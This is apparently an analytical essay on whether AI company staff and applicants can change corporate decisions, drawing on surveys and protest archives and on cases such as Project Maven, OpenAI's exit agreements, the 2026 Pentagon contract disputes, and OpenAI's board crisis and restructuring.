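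The engineers chose to take part, so Widder and colleagues don't claim to know how common any of these experiences are. They recruited partly through a blog post, *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022), which urged engineers to ask how their systems might be used and to find another job if the answers didn't satisfy them. Readers who filled in the survey were probably more willing than most to speak up. A 2024 survey of 421 developers gives a better idea of how common such concerns are. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but most would ignore the problem if work put them in a compromising position, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

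### Archives of disputes

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, drew on an archive of press reports covering more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020. Only 25 involved AI. Ten of those were protests against specific contracts, and several others were by couriers, drivers and content moderators objecting to their own pay or treatment.

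The archive can't show whether questions work. It includes only actions that involved at least two employees and were reported in the news, so it leaves out an employee who asks a question alone. The list of AI actions gives the date, the company, the type of protest and usually the number of people, but doesn't systematically record whether the company conceded. The number of people is also uncertain. For Google employees' 2018 petition against a Pentagon contract, Belfield gives 3,000 signatures, Boag and colleagues 4,000, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan 5,000, perhaps because people kept signing.

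Boag and colleagues later sorted 150 ethics-related actions from the same archive by method. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. They then described several campaigns in detail, but they chose campaigns that had succeeded and didn't calculate a success rate.

*No Simple Fix* records outcomes, though for a different kind of dispute. It covers 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which AI harmed workers and the responsible party was their employer or a platform they depended on. Few of these workers built AI systems. Employers fixed the problem or compensated the workers in 26% of cases. When hard-to-replace workers objected to how software managed them, employers acted in six of seven cases.

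But in another group of seven incidents, where an algorithm had done a skilled worker's job badly, employers fixed five without any recorded complaint from the workers. The mistakes were often visible to the public, so management had its own reasons to correct them. If staff had signed a petition the week before, they might well have taken credit for the corrections.

### Why publicised cases mislead

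Publicised disputes aren't a random sample of staff objections. If employees raise 100 objections and companies give way on 10, the success rate is 10%. But if reporters hear about 8 of the successes and 12 of the 90 refusals, press coverage will show 8 successes in 20 objections, or 40%.

Protest archives can also undercount successes. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that workers tend to protest together when other ways of influencing the company have failed or don't exist. If a manager quietly changes a plan after one good question, nobody has a reason to protest, so the success is never recorded in an archive.

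The success rate of complaints made only inside the company is misleadingly high in *No Simple Fix*. Employers resolved all seven, across two groups of cases, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warn that companies are happy to publicise complaints they have resolved, while workers whose complaints go nowhere often turn to a journalist or a lawyer. Those cases are then recorded as media campaigns or lawsuits.

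The same problem affects a review of six named AI whistleblowers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns at AI companies. The review found that some company-level change followed in every case. But whistleblowers whose warnings change nothing are less likely to become well known, and "some form of change" is a low bar. For example, after Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, Microsoft updated some safety features but never withdrew the product.

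### What AI companies' own staff report

Surveys of AI companies' own staff are more relevant, but they mostly measure whether people feel able to speak. Most of the employees AIWI surveyed at leading AI developers didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half lacked confidence in their ability to tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations.

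These findings suggest that companies hear fewer concerns than their staff have, but they don't show how companies respond to the ones they hear. AIWI also says it doesn't compare or rank companies. That probably makes employees more willing to answer, but it means nobody can use the results to check whether companies whose staff speak up more also change more.

### What is known about applicants' questions

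Without a study of applicants' questions themselves, some of the closest evidence comes from engineers in Widder and colleagues' study who turned down offers or dropped out of interviews over ethical concerns. One, who had worked on weapons, began asking interviewers what their company sold and what the project involved. He asked in order to choose an employer, and the study doesn't report whether his questions affected the companies. The researchers left for future work how often job-seekers weigh such concerns and how much priority they give them.

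AI companies could collect the missing data themselves. For every senior offer, a recruiter would record which topics the applicant asked about, using a fixed list of about twelve, and whether the applicant accepted. A few months later, when applicants no longer had to be polite to the recruiter, an outside firm would ask those who had declined why they did. Researchers who hadn't seen these records would list the company's policy changes on the same topics and grade each from 1 to 4. They could then check whether policy changes on a topic tended to follow a rise in questions or refusals over it.

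A scandal over exit agreements could prompt both the questions and the change, so matching the two lists wouldn't show that the questions caused the change. To test that, the company could pick six of the twelve topics at random every quarter and send its executives and directors a summary of applicants' questions on those six only. Scandals would be as likely to affect the chosen topics as the others, so any consistent difference in later policy changes would come from the summaries. The company would still have to pass on any warning of a specific danger immediately.

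One company would be too few to show whether the summaries had an effect. With five companies over two years, there would be 480 chances for a policy to change, half of them after executives had seen a summary. If policies changed 5% of the time without a summary and 10% with one, the researchers would expect 12 changes without a summary and 24 with one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. At a single company, they would expect two or three changes without a summary and about five with one, a difference that could easily be luck. The effect might also be harder to detect than these figures suggest, because executives would remember earlier summaries and hear about some questions in other ways.

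Applicants and a careers adviser could run a simpler experiment without the companies' help. The adviser would randomly assign volunteers with job offers to send one of two written versions of a question. This would show which wording gets a clear answer. It would not show whether asking changes policy, because all applicants to a company face the same policy and there are only a few companies to compare.

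Companies may not want to cooperate. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. A company that refused to take part in the lottery could still publish a yearly count of applicants' questions by topic, and outsiders could compare that count with later policy changes.

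## Disputes over contracts, political money and exit terms

Until an AI company publishes that kind of count, the best evidence comes from disputes that became public. Staff took part in all of those below, through petitions, leaks, resignations and hard questions at meetings. None appears to have started with an applicant's question, so they mostly show what organised or well-placed employees can achieve.

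### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. In spring 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a clear public policy that the company would never build warfare technology. Several employees resigned.

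Executives defended the work at first, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. In June 2018 they told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than staff had asked for, because Google also said it would keep working with the military in other ways.

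There is stronger evidence that staff caused this reversal than most others. Google had already signed the contract, employees made a specific request, and nothing suggests that executives were planning to drop it anyway. Academics and journalists also criticised the project, but most of the pressure came from inside the company.

It is harder to say how much the concession cost Google. The head of its cloud business told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that executives hoped far more business would follow. Later in 2018, Google also dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, credits the new principles for that decision. Google gave the same reason at the time, but added that it lacked some of the government certifications the work required.

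The change didn't last. Google was trying to win military business again by November 2021, according to *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021). On 4 February 2025, it removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that "nothing's changed about our principles", which he said had always been about making sure that benefits substantially outweighed harms. Turner, a research scientist who worked under Hassabis, replied that the point of a principle is to rule out an action before anyone is tempted by its benefits. Turner is right about the wording, because the 2018 principles listed things Google wouldn't do however large the benefit, and the 2025 version has no such list.

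Google's management also made another revolt harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

Staff therefore reached level 3, a changed decision. Nobody outside management could enforce the weapons pledge, although it looked like a binding commitment, and management deleted it less than seven years after making it.

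### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned as part of their pay, if they refused to sign a secret agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

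Former employees brought the terms to light without a petition, by talking to the news site Vox. It published the story on 17 May, in the same week that the leaders of the superalignment team resigned. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision, which he said he hadn't known about. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the terms. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

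Altman also said that his staff had already been rewriting the exit papers for about a month. If so, OpenAI might have dropped the clause for employees who left later even without the publicity. But it would have been much less likely to write to people who had already signed, since their silence did it no harm and few could complain without breaking the agreement.

OpenAI was also in a weak position to resist. Six months earlier, hundreds of its employees and managers had threatened to quit together to get Altman rehired, as Goldman (2024) recalled in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*. Employees had just learned how much bargaining power they had, and they were now reading about a clause that applied to all of them.

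This was a level 4 change for the people OpenAI released, because they could rely on the company's letter if it ever sued them. New employees have less protection. OpenAI's managers could put a similar clause in future contracts, although California's SB 53 would now stop them from using it to block certain warnings about catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's agreements and its explanation

Critics soon asked whether Anthropic had similar terms. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish answered on a public forum. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. The company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the clauses since 1 June. He said anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements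 had been unclear on this point. Anthropic also would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns, he said.

The word "unclear" caused the argument. Former employees said their agreements had explicitly forbidden them to mention the clause, and at least one person had objected to the terms without success. The critic who wrote the November 2025 questions for Anthropic's staff concluded that McCandlish had lied. The former employees' testimony is good evidence that his description was wrong for at least some agreements, but it doesn't show that he knew it was wrong. A co-founder may never have read the severance papers, and the wording may have varied between agreements. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing the old templates.

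The dates suggest that OpenAI's example influenced Anthropic, which began removing its clauses about a week after OpenAI released its former employees and explained the change only when outsiders asked. Former OpenAI staff who spoke to a journalist may therefore have changed the terms at a rival company.

Dropping the clause from new agreements was a level 3 change. McCandlish's assurance to people who had already signed was weaker than OpenAI's releases because it covered only safety concerns. Anthropic went further in its promise about such clauses in that October's scaling policy, but it can amend the policy.

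### The Pentagon's demand, and Anthropic's refusal

In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. In late February the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both limits by 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th or be labelled a "supply chain risk".

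Amodei refused. The Pentagon applied the label and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Emails that a court later released show that Amodei and a Pentagon undersecretary, Emil Michael, had been arguing over these limits, not over access to the technology, according to Constantin's article *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sued. One federal judge called the Pentagon's action illegal retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). After losing by two votes to one, Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

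Anthropic's refusal shouldn't be counted as a victory for its staff. The company was keeping terms it already had, so there was no decision to reverse, and nobody appears to have credited a staff petition with the refusal. Staff may have mattered more afterwards. According to Curi, researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to strike a deal with the Pentagon, though she doesn't describe what they did. We don't know what Anthropic would otherwise have signed, so we can't judge whether they changed the outcome.

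Anthropic was not refusing military work in general. Government records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

### OpenAI signs, then amends

The day before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Early on, nearly 50 people from OpenAI and 175 from Google had signed, The Decoder reported. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

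Altman seemed to agree with them. On the Friday he said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he also told employees the government was willing to write those limits into a contract. That evening, hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal.

The published terms disappointed many who had signed the letter. OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. The contract forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only in line with existing law. American law lets government agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers, so an agency could legally use an AI model to build detailed profiles of millions of people from that data.

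Altman went back to the Pentagon to change the wording, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). He admitted that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", City AM reported in *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published new language saying that the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The restriction now expressly covers personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

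The amendment closed a gap, though the word "intentionally" is open to interpretation. The weapons clause didn't change. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that this is enough because its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It also points out that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed.

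OpenAI's staff objected loudly, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT over the same contract and the press was hostile, so the reversal alone is weak evidence that staff caused it. The reversal was a level 3 change. OpenAI can hold the Pentagon to the new clause, but its employees can't, and OpenAI and the Pentagon could amend it again.

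### Google signs anyway

Turner tried harder than almost anyone to stop Google from making a similar deal, and his account shows in unusual detail where a request can fail. He has a stake in the dispute, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

Turner first asked whose departure Google would notice. He thought a hundred ordinary research engineers could quit without changing Pichai's mind, but that losing a few hard-to-replace people might change it. He settled on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed the two limits, and about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. In March, Dean and other researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

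Turner also offered Google a specific 25-page proposal, which he wrote on vacation days with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. It included contract language that would require human control over each use of force and forbid AI profiling of people who weren't already under investigation. It also proposed a review body of seven senior staff to advise on military contracts. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to AI employees would disclose when they had.

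On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't reply at first. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the idea but told him an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that Google might sign before then, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He never received an evaluation. Meanwhile, managers had assured him that Google wouldn't accept "all lawful use".

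In late April, after more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified AI work, news broke that Google had signed a contract for such work with the Pentagon. The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google cannot veto lawful uses and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said OpenAI's contract appeared to give some guarantee against surveillance that Google's lacked, though OpenAI had published less of its text.

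Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that the company never clearly informed employees that it was negotiating or had signed the deal, and that many didn't know about it. The staff letter grew to around a thousand signatures but didn't change the terms.

Turner then resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) described the October departure of research engineer Sofia Liguori. The BBC found several more people at DeepMind who had recently resigned, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

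This doesn't disprove Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal. Turner is only inferring from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave. Dean was still at Google when the company signed and had gone to Anthropic by August, too late for his departure to give him leverage over the deal.

Employee pressure made Google look like a less dependable weapons supplier to some Pentagon officials, even though the employees lost the argument in 2026. The New York Times reported in March that these officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the court brief had added to their worries. But the reluctance didn't last, and Google's memo gave staff only an answer, which is level 1.

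Google can turn down military work without a staff campaign. On 11 February, before any of these petitions, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Reviewers could object to the swarm project's obvious use, but they have much less to review in a contract for "any lawful government purpose".

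### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder. He and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on US elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that the group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI or limits on new data centres. Meanwhile, OpenAI was saying publicly that it supported thoughtful regulation.

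Early in 2026, Lehane told staff in a memo that OpenAI itself gave nothing to super PACs because it wanted to control its own political spending, but that employees could support whomever they liked (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Brockman was an employee too, so the policy let him keep giving. Staff raised the subject again at the May meeting with Lehane. Some also made political donations that opposed their leaders' position.

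On 1 June, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a blog post for employees, according to internal Slack messages that Lovely obtained. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that no outside political group spoke for the company, that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. This wording was new, but it did not affect the funding.

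At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, saying the whole thing had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He didn't say he had changed his mind about the group. A donation distracts a company's president only if people keep bringing it up, so his remark is fairly good evidence that the objections mattered. But he was speaking to the people who had objected, and the group had also drawn intense criticism from outside OpenAI.

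Brockman had changed a decision, which is level 3, but the decision was his own, not the company's. The first $25 million was gone, the midterm elections were about five weeks away, and Leading the Future had other rich backers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Having no plans to donate also doesn't rule out donating later. The next day OpenAI dismissed Balesni and the two other safety researchers.

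### OpenAI's late support for state bills

OpenAI's position on state regulation changed during the same months. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315. On 9 September it endorsed four bills in California, including SB 813, which would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. The other two concerned children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The legislature had already passed all four, and they needed only the governor's signature, so OpenAI's support came too late to help win the votes.

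Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation. The company's spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but attributed the change to the progress of OpenAI's own technology. Lehane gave the same reason in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), writing that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills after a recent jump in capabilities. Insiders also mentioned the public backlash, and Curi reports a further motive, which was that companies had come to expect some regulation and were trying to shape it.

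The bills offer a partial test. A jump in capabilities is a good reason to want independent assessors and DNA screening, but it hardly explains support for protecting children from companion chatbots, for which public anger is a more natural cause. OpenAI also hired three specialists in state policy, with ties to both parties, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). A company that expected state laws to pass and wanted a say in them would make such hires, whatever its researchers thought.

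The staff and the company may be giving partly the same explanation for the company's change of mind on the bills about assessors and auditors. Executives learn what their models can do from the researchers who build and test them. If those researchers report a worrying result and argue that it calls for outside audits, a spokesperson can truthfully say that the technology changed the company's mind, and the researchers would also be right to take credit.

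A source close to the Trump administration, who had no reason to flatter the staff, complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. But the source was observing OpenAI from Washington, and a White House official described the company as an incredible partner. Staff probably had some influence, but no published message or dated decision shows how much.

OpenAI's endorsement of the bills was another level 3 change, since the company can still oppose the next bill. Any of these bills that become law will bind OpenAI, but legislators will have imposed that constraint.

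### What the successes had in common

A plausible explanation is that companies give way when a request is specific, when outsiders can see whether they have complied, and when they give up little by complying. The table applies these tests to each case where staff wanted a change.

| Case | Specific request? | Could outsiders check? | Cheap to grant? | Level reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
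| Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Partly: a small contract, but more might have followed | 3, later reversed |
| OpenAI's exit terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 for former staff |
| Anthropic's exit terms | Yes | Yes, through former staff | Yes | 3 |
| OpenAI's surveillance clause | Yes | Only the published wording | Yes, once the Pentagon agreed | 3 |
| Google's classified contract | Yes | Only through leaks | No | 1 |
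| Brockman's donation | Yes | Yes | Yes for OpenAI | 3, by Brockman |
| State bills | Unclear | Yes | Fairly | 3 |

Turner gave Google finished contract language, which was more specific than what the Maven petitioners or OpenAI's critics offered, but he got nothing. Vague requests might still do worse, but these cases include too few of them to tell.

Employee pressure seems to work better when contracts and protests are visible, and companies can reduce that visibility. The Maven protest spread through mailing lists that Google later closed, and in 2026 some employees hadn't heard of the contract their colleagues were petitioning against. OpenAI announced its deal and published the main clauses, so critics could point out that they lacked wording on purchased data, and the company could add it.

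How much a company or executive stood to lose by giving in separates the cases best. Rewriting exit papers costs almost nothing, and Brockman saved $25 million by giving in. Google, if it had given in, would have risked the treatment Anthropic was getting, when several of its competitors had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. This may be hindsight, since any concession looks small once a company has made it. In 2018, Google executives who hoped for much larger military contracts probably didn't think leaving Maven was a small concession, but Google left anyway. Seven famous cases are also too few to settle the matter.

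A concession can also require a company to give up more over time. Google's weapons pledge meant giving up little business while the company had few military customers, but more once the Pentagon began to spend heavily on AI. OpenAI gains very little by silencing people who left years ago, so it would probably have stood by its releases of former employees even if they hadn't been binding.

Some of Google's staff seem to have similarly concluded that they should ask for something easier to grant. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan no longer hoped to undo the contract, and wanted to use "the little leverage that exists" to get more transparency from the company's leaders. That would be a far smaller sacrifice for Google than breaking with the Pentagon, but when Turner published his account, the company still hadn't announced the deal to its own employees.

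## Disputes over mission, control and the pace of development

Employees have also fought over who controls an AI company and how fast it should build more capable models. These decisions bear more directly on a company's purpose than a contract or donation does. In the biggest dispute, both sides claimed to be defending the mission, and the staff defeated the directors who had a legal duty to it.

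### OpenAI's staff and board, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. Removing the chief executive was the strongest step they could take if they stopped trusting him.

Investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. The directors refused and on Sunday night named Emmett Shear, a technology executive, as interim chief executive. On Monday, employees sent the board a letter demanding that it resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, who had quit in protest. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. About 700 of roughly 770 employees soon signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted three days earlier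 to remove Altman. By Wednesday, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The evidence that this letter changed a decision is stronger than for most staff actions. The board had already acted, the demand was specific, and the directors had resisted investors until the letter arrived. They could have kept defying shareholders, but not run an AI company with only 70 people. Microsoft's offer helped a great deal because it made the staff's threat to leave believable.

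The letter is much weaker evidence that staff will use this power to defend the charter. They used it against the directors, whose legal duty was to put the mission first. Carrying out their threat would also have moved most of OpenAI's researchers to Microsoft, an ordinary listed company that had never adopted the charter.

The signatories instead accused the board of undermining the mission. They complained that directors had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". But the charter supports the directors on this point, since it allows OpenAI to fulfil its mission by helping others build AGI. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter about a later dispute, quotes Brockman himself as once saying, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

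Rose Chan Loui, who directs a programme on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, has pointed out that employees also had a financial interest in the company they were trying to save. Many were about to sell some of their stock in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that deal at risk. An employee who cared only about money would have signed the letter, but so would one who sincerely thought the board had made a terrible mistake, and perhaps one who didn't want to be among the few holdouts. The number of signatures doesn't show how many employees signed for each reason.

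There is a good case for the staff's decision to sign. They wrote that they had repeatedly asked the board for specific facts and received no written evidence. Shear, whom the board had just chosen, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. On what they knew that Monday, employees were choosing between a leader they knew and four directors who wouldn't explain themselves, rather than between safety and their stock. Someone who fully believed in the charter could have signed because they thought a ruined OpenAI would leave AGI to less careful companies.

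Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different account in 2024, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the dismissal had more to do with the mission than employees could have known, and the board made a serious mistake by not explaining it. Directors who want to enforce a mission against a popular chief executive need many staff to stay, and staff are unlikely to stay if they haven't been told the reasons for the decision.

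### The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that the nonprofit's control was critical to the mission, and had used it to recruit. According to the brief, Altman stressed the importance of that control at a staff meeting in late 2020, around the time that several researchers were leaving to found Anthropic. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, who had since joined Anthropic, told the court he had come to believe that the charter was a smokescreen that attracted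 idealistic people without restraining the company.

What OpenAI told recruits about its structure became part of a legal argument years later. If an applicant keeps a company's written answer about who controls it, a court or regulator may one day want to see that answer.

Later that month, former employees, legal scholars, AI researchers and nonprofit leaders addressed a letter, *Not for Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It starts from OpenAI's founding documents, which dedicate the organization to AGI that benefits humanity and rule out private gain as its purpose. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that mission. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it kept the nonprofit in charge and capped investors' profits. Altman told Congress in 2023 that this structure kept the company focused on its long-term mission. The letter asks why, a year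 later, the same safeguards had become obstacles to that mission.

The letter's main legal argument was that the attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to the public under the existing structure, but under OpenAI's plan only shareholders, who would normally want more profit, could sue over how the company balanced profit against public benefit. The signatories also argued that control of a leading AI company served the charity's purpose better than any amount of money could. They asked the attorneys general to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop the restructuring.

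On 5 May 2025, less than two weeks after the letter came out, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The final terms followed in October. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, required the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. OpenAI must also tell her office in advance about significant governance changes. The table compares the final terms with what the letter's signatories feared.

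| Safeguard | Before the restructuring | OpenAI's first plan, according to the letter | Final terms, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nonprofit controls the company | Yes | No | Yes |
| The mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Attorneys general can enforce a duty to the mission | Yes | No | Partly, through the Foundation and the signed terms |
| Investors' profits have a cap | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
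| AGI would belong to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default | No, though the nonprofit controls the company that would own it |
| OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safer rival close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Still in the charter, which nobody outside OpenAI can enforce |

The campaigners got their main request but failed to keep the profit cap. The result was a binding commitment from OpenAI, which is a level 4 change, but the attorneys general made it binding.

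Former staff probably deserve only a modest share of the credit. By Bonta's account, his office spent a year and a half on the matter before October 2025, so its investigation began about a year before the letter arrived. Musk was suing, and a coalition of California nonprofits and labour groups had asked Bonta to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI attributed its change of plan to civic leaders and to its talks with the two attorneys general. With so many others also putting pressure on OpenAI, the reversal alone is weak evidence of any one group's influence.

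Unlike the others, former employees could still testify about what Altman told staff, not just cite his public statements to Congress. Their evidence made it harder for OpenAI to present the nonprofit's control as a technicality that nobody had relied on. Those who still held OpenAI stock were also arguing against their own financial interest, since lifting the profit cap could make their stock more valuable. That makes them more believable than the 2023 signatories, who stood to gain financially from what they argued for.

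### "Safely", the charter and the newer principles

American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax filing. In its filing for 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, submitted during the last stage of the restructuring, OpenAI said only that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

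The new sentence is almost identical to the one in the 2018 charter, which also omits "safely" and covers safety in a separate section. Critics focused on the loss of that word, but the removal of OpenAI's claim to be free from the need to make a financial return seems more important. OpenAI had made that claim since its founding announcement in 2015, and dropped it just as it removed the cap on investors' profits. The claim would have been hard to defend in a company with ordinary shareholders.

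In April 2026, OpenAI published five principles, beginning with "democratization". This is similar to the charter's first heading, on distributing AGI's benefits broadly. OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn the charter, so it now has two lists of principles.

OpenAI's charter once had more legal weight than it does today. When OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, it said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's obligation to the charter first, even if this cost them some or all of their financial stake. These agreements protected OpenAI from people who wanted more profit, but didn't give employees a way to make it keep the charter's promises. For example, an investor could not easily complain if OpenAI stopped competing to help a rival, but nobody could sue to make it do so.

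*Not for Private Gain* noted in April 2025 that OpenAI hadn't said whether the new corporation would honour the charter. The October terms protect the one-sentence mission and set rules for safety decisions, but they don't appear to make the charter's promise to help a rival enforceable. OpenAI's directors and managers therefore still decide how far to follow the charter.

There is no public evidence that employees or applicants influenced the tax filing or the principles. By April 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, which would have been an obvious place for staff to argue about the wording. An internal draft with comments, or a former employee's account of the discussion, could show that employees or applicants had some effect. Without such evidence, these count only as changes of wording (level 2), and nobody outside the company knows who asked for them.

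### The petition to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that Curi and the dismissed OpenAI researchers mention. It warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that each company and country faces too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

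The petition doesn't ask any company to do anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

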